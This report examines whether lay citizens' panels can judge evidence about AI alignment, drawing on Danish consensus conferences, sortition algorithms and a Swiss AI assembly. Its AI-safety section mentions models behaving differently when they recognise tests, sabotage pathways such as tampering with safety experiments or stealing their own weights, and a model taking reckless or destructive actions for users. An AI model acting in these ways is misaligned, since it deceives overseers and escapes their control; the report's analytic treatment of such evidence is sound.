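# Citizens' assemblies and consensus conferences as judges of AI safety evidence

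## What these citizen panels are and what AI safety evidence looks like

A mini-public is a small group of ordinary citizens who resemble the wider population and who learn about an issue, deliberate and report their conclusions, usually to a public authority. Organisers pick the members mostly by lottery, and experts and interested parties brief them. *Forms of Mini-Publics*, by Escobar and Elstub, traces the idea to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote about it in 1989, although Ned Crosby had already designed the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971. The database behind the OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* holds 733 cases from 1979 to 2023, nearly all of them in OECD member countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies.

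Panels have taken up electoral reform, abortion, hospital sites, gene technology and, more recently, AI. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) mentions "alignment assemblies" that organisers ran with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI to find out what the public wants from AI. But it is easier for people to say what they want from a technology than to judge whether a particular system is safe.

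### From remit to response

A mini-public starts from a remit, which sets out the question the panel must answer and what its sponsor promises to do with the answer. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, part of a how-to guide from a non-profit that promotes these panels, calls for a neutral question in plain language and a public commitment to respond to the recommendations or act on them. DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023) also rules out questions that can be answered yes or no, combine two questions, or promote a solution. "Is this AI system safe to release?" breaks two of these rules, because it can be answered yes or no and it combines the question of how dangerous the system is with the question of how much danger people should accept.

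Organisers select panel members by sortition, or lottery. They commonly send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations to random people, then hold a second lottery among those who say yes. They adjust this second draw so that the panel matches the population on age, sex, location and some marker of social background, such as education. Canadian practitioners call this procedure a "civic lottery". Escobar and Elstub point out that the result isn't strictly a random sample, because only people who express an interest reach the second draw.

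The members then study an information kit prepared by a group of specialists with differing views. DemocracyNext suggests a kit of 50 to 200 pages. The same group arranges the witnesses, who are experts and interested parties that testify and answer the panel's questions. Under good practice, members can also call their own witnesses if they think someone is missing.

After that, the members deliberate, mostly in small groups with a trained facilitator, and draft recommendations over several rounds. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold for including a recommendation at 75 to 80 per cent of the members. Panels tend to exceed such thresholds easily. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of the proposed policies had more than 90 per cent agreement. Lopsided votes are therefore normal for these panels, and one on an AI system wouldn't by itself show that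 the members had understood the evidence.

Finally, the panel delivers its report and the sponsor replies. The reply matters because the recommendations don't always bind the sponsor. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* recommends a formal public response listing what the sponsor will and won't implement, with reasons, followed by a progress report after three months and then every six months.

### The main formats

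The length of this sequence varies with the format. A citizens' assembly usually has 40 to 150 members, who meet over several days or weekends and make policy recommendations. A citizens' jury has roughly 12 to 35 members, who hear witnesses and answer a set question, somewhat like a court jury. In a consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology developed in 1987, about 15 lay people write questions, put them to experts in public and draft an agreed report.

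The Deliberative Poll, which James Fishkin devised in 1988, is closer to opinion research. A representative sample of people answer a survey, receive a briefing, discuss the issues, and answer the survey again. Researchers often compare the results with those of a control group surveyed without the briefing and discussion.

Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD study, gives averages from 289 cases up to 2020:

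| Format | People | Meeting days | First to last meeting | Output | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations, often with a minority report | Usually a majority vote |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Recommendations or a "verdict" | Members work towards a common answer |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks | Agreed report | Usually full consensus |
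| Deliberative Poll | 226 | 1.6 | Consecutive days | Opinions before and after | No joint decision; organisers add up individual answers |

The assembly row is based on only six cases, with between 36 and 161 members. The names are also used inconsistently. Česnulaitytė reclassified five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries because their design fitted that category better.

For a disputed claim about an AI system, a panel's decision rule probably matters more than its size. A consensus conference can report as agreed only what every member will sign, so one stubborn doubter can remove a sentence. A Deliberative Poll reports how opinion divided, such as 55 to 45. An assembly that votes by majority gives a clear answer whichever side wins, and the losing side may get a minority report.

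### What a panel on AI safety would see

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Alignment evidence is anything people offer to show that a system is or isn't aligned, such as test results, reports and arguments.

The most familiar kind is the behavioural test, in which researchers put a model through many situations and record what it does. For instance, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had shown a low level of misaligned behaviour in an automated assessment, similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Misaligned behaviour includes deceiving people and helping a user misuse the model.

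One weakness of a result like that is evaluation awareness. If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour shows less about how it behaves elsewhere. Testers also can't try everything. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations, explaining that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

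A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, safety tests and known faults. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, includes material on cybersecurity skills, a wide-ranging alignment assessment and an assessment of the model's welfare. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the card for those two models at 319 pages. The reviewer, who had been through several similar cards, admits to skipping parts. That card alone is well over the 200 pages that DemocracyNext allows for a panel's whole information kit.

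The cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, came out within about three months, on 1 September. Citizens' assemblies last 47 weeks on average, so the model an assembly set out to judge would be several versions old before the assembly finished.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is more selective than a system card, which can list findings side by side, because it has to connect its findings to a conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the method is common in nuclear power and aviation.

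The plainest AI example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which puts the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains that the team first planned to support this estimate with three independent arguments: the model isn't capable of serious sabotage, it doesn't intend any, and staff would catch it if it tried. None was strong enough alone, because unmonitored models could already do a good deal of harm, nobody could rule out rare lapses in the model's character, and no leading developer had all the monitoring it would need.

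The team listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model tampering with safety experiments or stealing a copy of itself. They defended a few dozen smaller claims, then spent a couple of pages on each pathway arguing that the claims together made that pathway unlikely. The document was about 60 pages long and took six months to produce.

Bowman calls the document a "risk report" because in other industries "safety case" implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, and AI safety has neither yet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats those older industries as a model to borrow from. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is more critical of the borrowing so far and finds basic problems in how alignment researchers understand safety cases and their purpose.

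Outside evaluators supply another kind of evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with access to some non-public material. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A panel could easily mistake this for a finding that the risk is high, but a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. METR had earlier agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report while disputing some details.

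The last kind of evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations as well as its outputs. If a model declines a chance to cheat, for example, researchers might check whether an internal pattern that usually goes with recognising a test was active at that moment. If it was, the refusal is weaker evidence of honesty. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and drew on interpretability analyses in the same passage. Lay members couldn't inspect such computations themselves, so they would depend on a specialist's reading.

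### Three questions that tend to run together

When people ask whether an AI system is safe, they usually want to know what is true about the system, how much risk is acceptable, and whether the people vouching for it deserve trust.

Suppose testers report that a model sabotages one task in 100,000. It is a factual question whether that figure is right and whether it would hold outside the laboratory. Whether the rate is tolerable depends on the use, since a games studio and a hospital could both accept the figure as accurate and decide differently. A third question is whether the testers would have published a worse figure.

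Professional risk managers already separate questions of fact from questions of acceptability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats risk analysis and risk evaluation as different stages, and reports that fast technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. Risk evaluation, the stage that judges acceptability, uses a risk threshold, which is a stated level of risk above which nobody may develop or release the system. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the big developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

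In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new rating reflects the company's view of the facts, but a citizen would still have to decide whether a "low" risk is acceptable.

People can also trust figures without trusting whoever presents them. *Evidence vs Democracy* cites a British poll in which 90 per cent of people trusted the accuracy of the national statistics office, but only 26 per cent trusted the government to present official statistics honestly. This distinction is harder to make with AI because the developer often both produces the figures and presents them. The Future of Life Institute found that the companies' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits,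 and even METR's critical review drew on material that Anthropic had shared with it.

### Two senses of legitimacy

A sponsor who convenes a panel usually hopes that its verdict will have legitimacy, which can mean two things. A decision has perceived legitimacy if people accept it as rightful, and normative legitimacy if they have good reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the first, or descriptive, sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime's legitimacy lay in its participants' beliefs about it.

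A verdict can have perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy. For example, a developer might pay for a panel on its own new model, invite only witnesses who favour release, and keep quiet about having done so. If 95 per cent of the members voted in favour and a poll found the public reassured, the verdict would have perceived legitimacy, at least until a journalist obtained the correspondence with the witnesses, but it would lack normative legitimacy from the start.

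Philosophers disagree about what counts as a good reason to accept a decision. Some look only at the procedure, while others also consider the quality of the outcome. Joseph Raz sets a demanding standard for outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. By that standard, a panel chosen by fair lottery and given a balanced list of witnesses would also have to be a better guide to the alignment evidence than a citizen's own opinion.

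The central questions are whether a few dozen people, picked largely by lottery, can judge evidence about an AI system's alignment well enough that everyone else has good reason to accept their verdict, and whether everyone else would then accept it.

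## How a Danish consensus conference works and what it changed

The Danish Board of Technology designed the consensus conference for technologies that experts disagree about, so its record can help show whether lay people can judge technical evidence. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) traces the idea to the United States, where panels of experts began meeting in 1977 to assess medical technologies. In the Danish version, lay citizens questioned the experts and made the judgments. Parliament set up the board in the mid-1980s, when many Danes were worried about technologies such as nuclear energy, and told it to stimulate public debate.

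### The procedure

Organisers begin by choosing a subject. Each year the board collected well over 100 suggestions from politicians, organisations, businesses and citizens and took up six or seven, according to Heierbacher in *The Danish Board of Technology*. One or two of these usually became consensus conferences. Hendriks reports that the format suited subjects that were topical, controversial and clearly limited in scope, and that involved a lot of expert knowledge. "Is AI safe?" is too broad a question, but one about a single use of a single system might be narrow enough.

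The organisers then appoint a planning committee of six to eight specialists in different aspects of the subject. Blok (2007) explains in *Experts on public trial* that the committee's main task is to keep a balance between disciplines. It approves the introductory material, which a science journalist often writes, and suggests experts for the panel to hear. Without the committee, the staff could let their own sympathies determine what the members read and whom they meet.

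The organisers next choose the 14 to 16 citizens. They start from a random selection, balance the group on traits such as sex and age, and try to screen out "hidden experts" among the applicants. They want people with no stake in the answer. According to teaching material from the Open University, lay members can speak for public values because they have no political or professional agenda.

A panel this small can still miss a minority view entirely. If one person in ten holds a certain view, a panel of 15 drawn at random has about a 21 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it (0.9 to the power of 15). Balancing the panel by age and sex helps only if the view is correlated with age or sex. Hendriks therefore describes these panels as demographically diverse but does not claim that they are statistically representative.

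The panel meets for two preparatory weekends to study the subject, get to know each other and write the questions for the conference. The facilitator is not an expert on the subject, so nobody with a professional opinion runs the discussion. Writing the questions is the panel's main protection against experts changing the subject. *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) quotes one of the format's promoters, who wanted a dialogue "on the lay panel's premises". German planning cells, in which several groups of about 25 citizens work in parallel, lack this protection because the organisers choose the topics and speakers beforehand.

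By the end of the second weekend, the members have also chosen their experts from the committee's list. This makes it harder for the organisers to stage a one-sided hearing, but they still could, because members new to the subject would struggle to notice who is missing from the list.

The conference lasts four days. On the first two, the experts answer the panel's questions before an audience of 50 to 100 people, often in a parliament building. The panel withdraws now and then to clear up misunderstandings and write follow-up questions. With rival experts and journalists listening, an expert can't easily give the panel a more optimistic account than colleagues would accept, and the chair can insist that experts answer the question the panel asked.

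The panel then retires for about 24 hours to write a report that all its members can accept. Because they write it themselves, neither the experts nor the organisers can soften the conclusions. At some conferences the experts may respond to the report, and the panel can then change its wording. The deadline leaves the 15 members little time to check whether they all understand the agreed sentences in the same way.

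On the last day the members present the report to politicians and the press. Danish politicians had no duty to consider it, according to Hendriks, although many people believe they did. Parliament and the parties were only expected to respond, according to *Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek, 2006). Publicity made the report harder to ignore, and the board kept subjects under discussion with local debates. *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (Levidow, 2007) counts more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology between 1987 and 1990.

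All this takes about eight meeting days over three months, twice the average of four days for consensus conferences in the OECD's figures. The board also allowed about a year for preparation. Hendriks puts the cost of one conference at $70,000 to $200,000. Like a full citizens' assembly, such a panel would probably report on an AI model after its successor had appeared.

### What parliament did afterwards

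The first conference, in 1987, covered gene technology in industry and agriculture, and the board timed it to coincide with a parliamentary debate. Levidow reports that parliament accepted a key recommendation from the panel and voted to exclude animals from the 1987 to 1990 national gene technology research programme.

Parliament was already moving in that direction. In 1986 a "green" majority had banned the release of genetically modified organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences. It had also funded an information campaign, with some of the money going to trade unions and to NOAH, the Danish affiliate of Friends of the Earth. A majority like that might have excluded animals even without the panel. But the panel's recommendation was specific and arrived while politicians were deciding the matter. It probably had real influence by giving a sympathetic majority a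 concrete demand to adopt, though much less than if it had changed parliament's mind.

The link is weaker for food irradiation, the use of radiation to kill microbes and pests in food. After a 1989 conference on the subject, parliament decided against irradiating any food except dry spices, and this timing is the main evidence that the conference influenced the decision. Goodin and Dryzek list it among the direct effects of the early conferences, along with the decision on animal research and a law limiting genetic screening by employers and insurers. They add that nobody can prove the conferences were decisive, and that sceptics might expect the government to have chosen the same policies anyway.

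Heierbacher describes a similar case involving blood tests for job applicants. A panel firmly opposed the tests, parliament discussed them, and a ban followed in 1992, "partly" because of the conference. In the same year, another panel considered the genetic manipulation of animals and judged it by its purpose. According to the Context Institute, the panel called it "entirely unacceptable" to create new kinds of pet this way but thought the same techniques ethically acceptable in the search for a cancer treatment. Its conclusions influenced later legislation.

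Foreign admirers have described such influence as routine, but Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, found it very hard to identify recommendations that had passed directly into Danish policy. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the celebrated examples all come from the first few years. The board went on to hold more than 20 conferences, and Hendriks notes that some had little or no direct effect on policy.

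Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed members of parliament by post and interviewed some of them in depth. He also used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public had heard of the conferences.

Heierbacher gives figures on members of parliament from a "recent European study", which may be Joss's. Three-quarters of the members knew the format, and about half of those had attended a conference. Only 13 per cent of those who knew the format thought that the conferences sometimes led to parliamentary discussions, debates or initiatives such as laws. So over a third of all members had attended a conference, but only about one in ten thought that the conferences sometimes had these effects.

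Bad timing was part of the problem. According to Heierbacher, the board's reports sometimes reached parliament years before it took up an issue, or a few months after it had decided. Joss concluded that citizen participation can help elected institutions assess technology but can't replace them, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate. Denmark in 1987 fits that description, since environmental groups and unions were ready to continue the argument after the panel finished.

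### One panel and its 19 experts

In May 2003 the board held a conference on environmental economics, which puts monetary values on things like clean air so that governments can weigh costs against benefits. This is perhaps the Danish case closest to AI safety evidence, because the panel judged a method of assessment and the people who practise it. Blok watched from the audience, studied the documents and interviewed the project's coordinator. Outsiders couldn't hear the panel's private discussions, so his explanation of why the members trusted some experts more than others is an inference from what they wrote.

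The subject was already political. A right-of-centre government had come to power in 2001 promising "more environment for money". It had set up an institute for environmental cost-benefit analysis under the statistician Bjørn Lomborg, whom critics called an anti-environmentalist, a label he rejected. The board asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses rather than staging a debate for or against it. Blok thinks this framing and the government's evident commitment to the method made outright rejection unlikely.

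Nine of the 19 experts were economists by training, and seven of those specialised in the environment. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, an environmental sociologist, a politician and representatives of a conservation group and of Denmark's Ethical Council.

The panel's answer was what Blok calls a "yes but". The members accepted environmental economics as a practical tool, provided that analysts always stated major uncertainties publicly, people from other disciplines helped design and check the studies, and politicians set the goals and kept responsibility for ethical choices. The members also complained that surveys asking what people would pay for nature treat respondents as consumers rather than citizens.

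The panel also noticed that the economists disagreed about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analysis shrinks future costs and benefits. The choice of rate can decide the result. Environmental damage worth 1 million kroner in 50 years' time is worth about 608,000 kroner today at a rate of 1 per cent, and about 141,000 at 4 per cent. An analyst who picks the higher rate can make a protective measure look like a waste of money without changing any facts about the environment. The panel worried about manipulation and wanted economists to agree on a rate.

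This disagreement had come into the open when the environmental sociologist, an outsider with experience of the survey methods in question, proposed a discount rate of zero. That would have wrecked the economists' calculations, and their answers to her revealed how far apart they were. The panel's statement repeated parts of her presentation almost word for word. A well-known natural scientist also made an impression by talking about "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody has thought of yet. The speakers who dealt mainly with ethics had less success, and Blok judged that opponents could easily dismiss them as vague.

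The most persuasive critics thus had an insider's understanding of the method. Blok calls such people "hybrid" experts and recommends that organisers look for them. On an AI panel, a hybrid expert could be someone who has run alignment tests and can explain how they mislead.

Many of the economists defended themselves badly. They stressed that they agreed on the basic principles, and several blamed the uncertainties on gaps in natural science. One argued that "a number is better than no number". The coordinator told Blok that panel members lost some respect for the economists because they seemed unable to listen, and some of the economists complained that the panel seemed unable to listen to them.

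It is hard to say how much of this was judgement of evidence. Recognising the importance of the discount rate was a real achievement for people who had met the subject a few weeks earlier. But the members may also have reacted to the speakers' manner or to the quarrel over Lomborg. The borrowed wording could mean that they had weighed the sociologist's argument, or simply that they had liked the best speaker. Their work had little effect on politicians. The parliamentary group on environmental policy never discussed the statement, which the coordinator found unusual and disappointing.

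### Several panels on genetically modified food

A single panel can't show whether another 15 people would have reached the same verdict. In March 1999 Denmark, Canada and Australia each held a consensus conference on food biotechnology. This was close to a repeated experiment, but not a controlled one, because the organisers were the Danish board, a Canadian research institution and an Australian advocacy group. Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck (2001) compared the three in *Publics at the technology table* and concluded that the model "travels well", meaning that it works outside northern Europe.

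Australia's first consensus conference supports them. Its 14 members included a stockbroker, a furniture maker and a tarot reader. Hendriks describes how they worked through difficult science and partisan testimony in two weekends and three days and delivered a report that stunned politicians and officials.

But a format can work in every country and still produce different verdicts, so a better test is to compare the Danish verdict with those of two other panels on genetically modified crops and food, held in Britain in 1994 and France in 1998. Levidow describes the British and French reports, and Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) summarises the Danish one.

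| | Britain, 1994 | France, 1998 | Denmark, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall view | Maximise benefits and minimise risks; regulation is strict but could improve | Possible economic benefits, under conditions | Very strict regulation, no complete ban |
| Consumers | Compulsory labels | Labels and traceable ingredients | Full information |
| Companies | No extension of patent rights | Multinationals could threaten farmers' independence | Rules to prevent monopolies |
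| Expertise | Changes to regulation | Public research on ecological risks; a citizens' commission within the scientific advisory committee | Public research funding, so that regulators know as much as manufacturers |
| Found only here | Economic and social structures must adapt | Part of the panel favoured a moratorium | Developing countries need access; few or no direct advantages so far |

All three panels accepted the technology conditionally, wanted consumers to know what they were eating and worried about the power of companies. They differed mostly in how long they were willing to wait and who else they considered, such as farmers or developing countries.

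This agreement is mildly encouraging, because random verdicts would be unlikely to match this well. But it may not come from good judgement alone. In Denmark and France, campaigners had raised similar worries before the panels met, although Britain had seen little public debate by 1994. And when a mixed group must agree on a text by the next day, "yes, with conditions" is the easiest answer to write. Blok notes that earlier conferences had also tended towards this kind of answer. A panel on an AI system would probably do the same, so a developer or regulator should read the conditions before treating a "yes" as reassuring.

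In Britain, people read the same report in opposite ways. The Science Museum, which ran the 1994 conference with money from a public research council, announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support". A campaign group reprinted extracts under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel differed from the government. Officials at the environment ministry found the report useful for defending their regulations against an industry that wanted fewer.

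The effect of the verdicts also depended on the country. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States and found that the potential of such panels varies greatly between political systems. The British parliament had no relevant decision to make in 1994. The French government announced its conference together with its decision to let farmers grow one type of modified maize, and critics accused it of consulting the public on a settled matter. The French panel wanted a citizens' commission inside the scientific advisory committee, but the parliamentary office that organised the conference recommended keeping the two apart.

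### The argument over consensus

The British organisers told their panel to write a single report and allowed no minority views. Levidow recounts that members had privately raised the question of who controls biotechnology, including who sets research priorities and who is accountable. The report narrowed this question largely to safety controls and patents, with little sign that some members had wanted to say more.

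Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. Horst and Irwin describe the view of the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who regards conflict as a permanent part of democratic politics and distrusts any claim to have resolved it. They also quote Felt and Wynne, two researchers on science and society, who ask why consensus should be more useful to policymakers than an account of where people disagree.

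Danish defenders reply that the critics misunderstand what kind of agreement the panels seek. Horst and Irwin trace the Danish idea of consensus to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest, poet and politician who believed that ordinary people, talking together, could find a common good that specialists miss. Panel members who follow this ideal ask what would be best for the whole country and don't trade concessions. Perko (2025) likewise distinguishes consensus in the Danish model from majority voting and negotiation.

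Klüver (1998), who worked at the board, also argues in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* that lay people do as fine a job as an ethicist could, with a political credibility that no single academic can have. Klüver cites the unanimous panel of 1992 as support. A split panel would presumably have less political credibility.

Blok offers a different defence. He calls the events "expert dissent conferences", because the experts quarrel in public before the panel agrees in private. In his view, the format reveals the disagreement that matters most, and the panel's agreed report doesn't hide it.

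Blok's answer is the strongest of these for technical evidence, but it covers only the experts, so a split within the panel still goes unreported. Suppose that 12 of 15 members find a developer's alignment tests convincing and three don't. All 15 could sign a sentence calling for further testing, and a regulator would learn almost nothing from it. Grundtvig's ideal also assumes a people with a shared language and culture, as Horst and Irwin point out, but AI companies sell the same model in many countries.

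Some of the agreement may also come from the deadline. Lay panels were expected to reach consensus in about a day, while Denmark's Council of Ethics, an expert committee that also aimed at consensus, found it very hard to agree on controversial issues and often reported where its members differed.

The French panel of 1998 reached a sensible compromise in which its members agreed on most of their report but recorded that part of the panel favoured a moratorium until the government had met their conditions. Readers could see both what everybody accepted and where the group divided. Members who know they can record a dissent have less reason to keep talking, but that seems acceptable when the panel is judging a disputed safety claim.

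### The end of the state board

The board's political support weakened after the change of government in 2001. In his New Year's speech for 2002, the prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, warned of a "tyranny of experts", and three weeks later his government published a list of committees to close. The list originally included the Board of Technology, although the board had spent 15 years helping lay people question experts. The board survived with less money. When Horst and Irwin wrote their article, it had not held a consensus conference since 2005 and had no plans for another.

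The government dissolved the board in 2011, according to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference* (2020). Its successor, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, is a private organisation that still uses the format. The old board received about 13 million kroner a year from the state, then worth $1.7 million, and kept in regular contact with parliamentary committees. Hendriks found little evidence that consensus conferences changed policy in other countries, where organisers often had no such public body behind them. Danish organisers have also lacked one since 2011.

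## Choosing the panel, the briefing and the expert witnesses

The Danish board could balance a panel of 15 people more or less by hand. A citizens' assembly has several times as many members and has to match the population on half a dozen traits at once, so many organisers now use software for the final draw. People still choose the briefing and the witnesses, and an organiser who wanted a particular verdict would find those easier to influence than the draw.

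### How the lottery works

If everyone accepted the invitation, organisers could draw names from the whole population with equal probability. Even then, as *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out, a panel could by bad luck leave out an entire group. In practice, most people ignore the invitation, and those who volunteer differ from those who don't, a problem known as self-selection bias. College graduates, for instance, tend to accept more often, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Organisers correct for this with quotas, which set the minimum and maximum number of seats for a group. A panel of 40, for example, might need between 19 and 21 women.

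Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 100 people volunteer for 20 seats and 70 of them have degrees, but the organisers want 8 graduates and 12 non-graduates to match the population. Each graduate then has about an 11 per cent chance of a seat (8 in 70), while each non-graduate has a 40 per cent chance (12 in 30). Without the quota, everyone would have a 20 per cent chance.

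With quotas on one trait, arithmetic largely determines each volunteer's chance of selection. With six or seven, an enormous number of panels can satisfy the quotas, and each volunteer's chance depends on how the software picks among them. Older programs added members one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to cause a quota problem later. Flanigan and colleagues tested one of these programs on data from ten real panels. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 per cent, yet the program gave some of them a chance of 0.03 per cent or less because their combination of traits made the quotas harder to meet.

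Their replacement, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It starts with a short list of valid panels and gives each a probability of being drawn, chosen to make the volunteers' chances as fair as possible. It then adds valid panels that would make the chances fairer, adjusting the probabilities as it goes. When no further panel would help, it uses those probabilities to draw one panel at random. For the 1,727 volunteers, the lowest chance rose to 2.6 per cent.

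Researchers disagree about which kind of fairness matters most. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes a rival aim of lowering the highest chance any volunteer has of getting a seat. This limits what a volunteer can gain by lying. In the example above, a graduate who hid the degree would more than triple their chance of a seat. A campaigner or someone with shares in an AI developer might think such a lie worthwhile.

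LEXIMIN also has the drawback that its list contains only a few panels, so two volunteers might always sit together or never do so. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. Their method is equivalent to drawing 40 names from a hat, checking the quotas, and starting again if the names don't meet them. Repeating the draw this way would take far too long, so their software uses shortcuts to reach the same result, and it succeeded on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The organiser can adjust only the quotas, which makes the draw easier to defend in public, but volunteers' chances of selection are less equal than under LEXIMIN.

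No method can protect every group. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes that quotas on single traits don't guarantee seats for combinations of them. A panel of 20 with ten women and ten people under 40 could be ten older women and ten younger men, with no young women. De Azevedo and Gölz found that their panels tended to contain a wider mix of combinations. When they removed one trait from the quotas, their panels were also more likely to match the population on that trait by chance. That would be useful for views about AI, which organisers may not think to balance.

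Some of the chosen members then drop out, often just before the first meeting. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compares dropout rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. The rates were higher among young people, racial minorities, Indigenous people, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education. Dropouts can therefore leave the panel much less representative than the quotas had made it.

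Organisers keep alternates on standby, but they have to choose them before they know who will leave. Some draw a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day, while others seat extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then simulate many possible sets of dropouts. Their program picks the alternates who would, on average, best restore the quotas. In tests on real data, this method kept panels more representative than the usual methods did, and with fewer alternates. The researchers assume that members drop out independently, so their predictions would be less accurate if, for example, a train strike kept everyone from one region at home.

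### A Swiss panel on AI, from letter to report

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The center worked with the University of Geneva, and the association Demoscan designed and ran the meetings. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents the process in unusual detail.

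The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 and over, balanced by age and sex. Each person was invited by letter to fill in a short questionnaire about AI and say whether they could attend for four days. Of these, 734 answered the questionnaire and 177 were willing and available, about one for every 40 letters. The organisers gave each volunteer a weight that brought the expected panel closer to their targets for age, sex, education and political position, then drew 40 names. When someone declined, the organisers drew a replacement from the remaining volunteers in the same way.

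| | Answered the survey (734) | Willing and available (177) | Seated (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The share of people with higher education rose by five points when people had to offer two weekends of their time, and the weighted draw then cut it by almost 12 points. About 15 of the 87 volunteers with higher education got a seat (17 per cent), compared with 25 of the 90 others (28 per cent). Vaud's share probably rose because the assembly met there, in Lausanne.

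The draw could correct only for differences among people who had volunteered. Nine in ten recipients never answered the questionnaire, and the EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject discouraged some who felt unfamiliar with AI. Someone without a degree who spends two weekends discussing AI may have little in common with a neighbour of the same age and education who ignored the letter.

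The organisers had also asked people how they felt about AI, but they didn't use the answers as a selection target. The organisers of the French climate convention of 2019 and 2020 likewise ignored attitudes to climate change when they chose its members, and Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, found that the members were more concerned about the environment than the general public. An AI panel could avoid this by asking candidates about their attitudes to AI and setting quotas based on the answers.

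Even a perfect lottery would leave a panel of 40 with a large sampling error. If the public is evenly split on a question, the 95 per cent margin for a random sample of 40 is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 15 percentage points. Anything from 14 to 26 members on one side would be unsurprising, so a vote of 24 to 16 wouldn't show that most people in the region agreed with the majority. An assembly of 150 would still have a margin of eight points. These margins also exclude bias from self-selection, which a larger panel wouldn't remove.

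Representativeness matters most when a panel decides how much risk is acceptable, because its answer is supposed to reflect what the public would think after learning about the issue. Even a perfectly representative split of opinion among members wouldn't settle whether a test result is sound.

### Four days in Lausanne

The members spent most of the first day learning about AI. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained its history, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models and Swiss AI projects. Two national parliamentarians, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, then discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's digital independence. On the second day the members heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, and sorted their concerns into eight groups.

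Two weeks later they returned and reduced the eight groups to five. Small working groups wrote objectives on the third day and proposals on the fourth. The whole assembly then debated the proposals and voted when it had to choose between them, while staff edited the text on a large screen.

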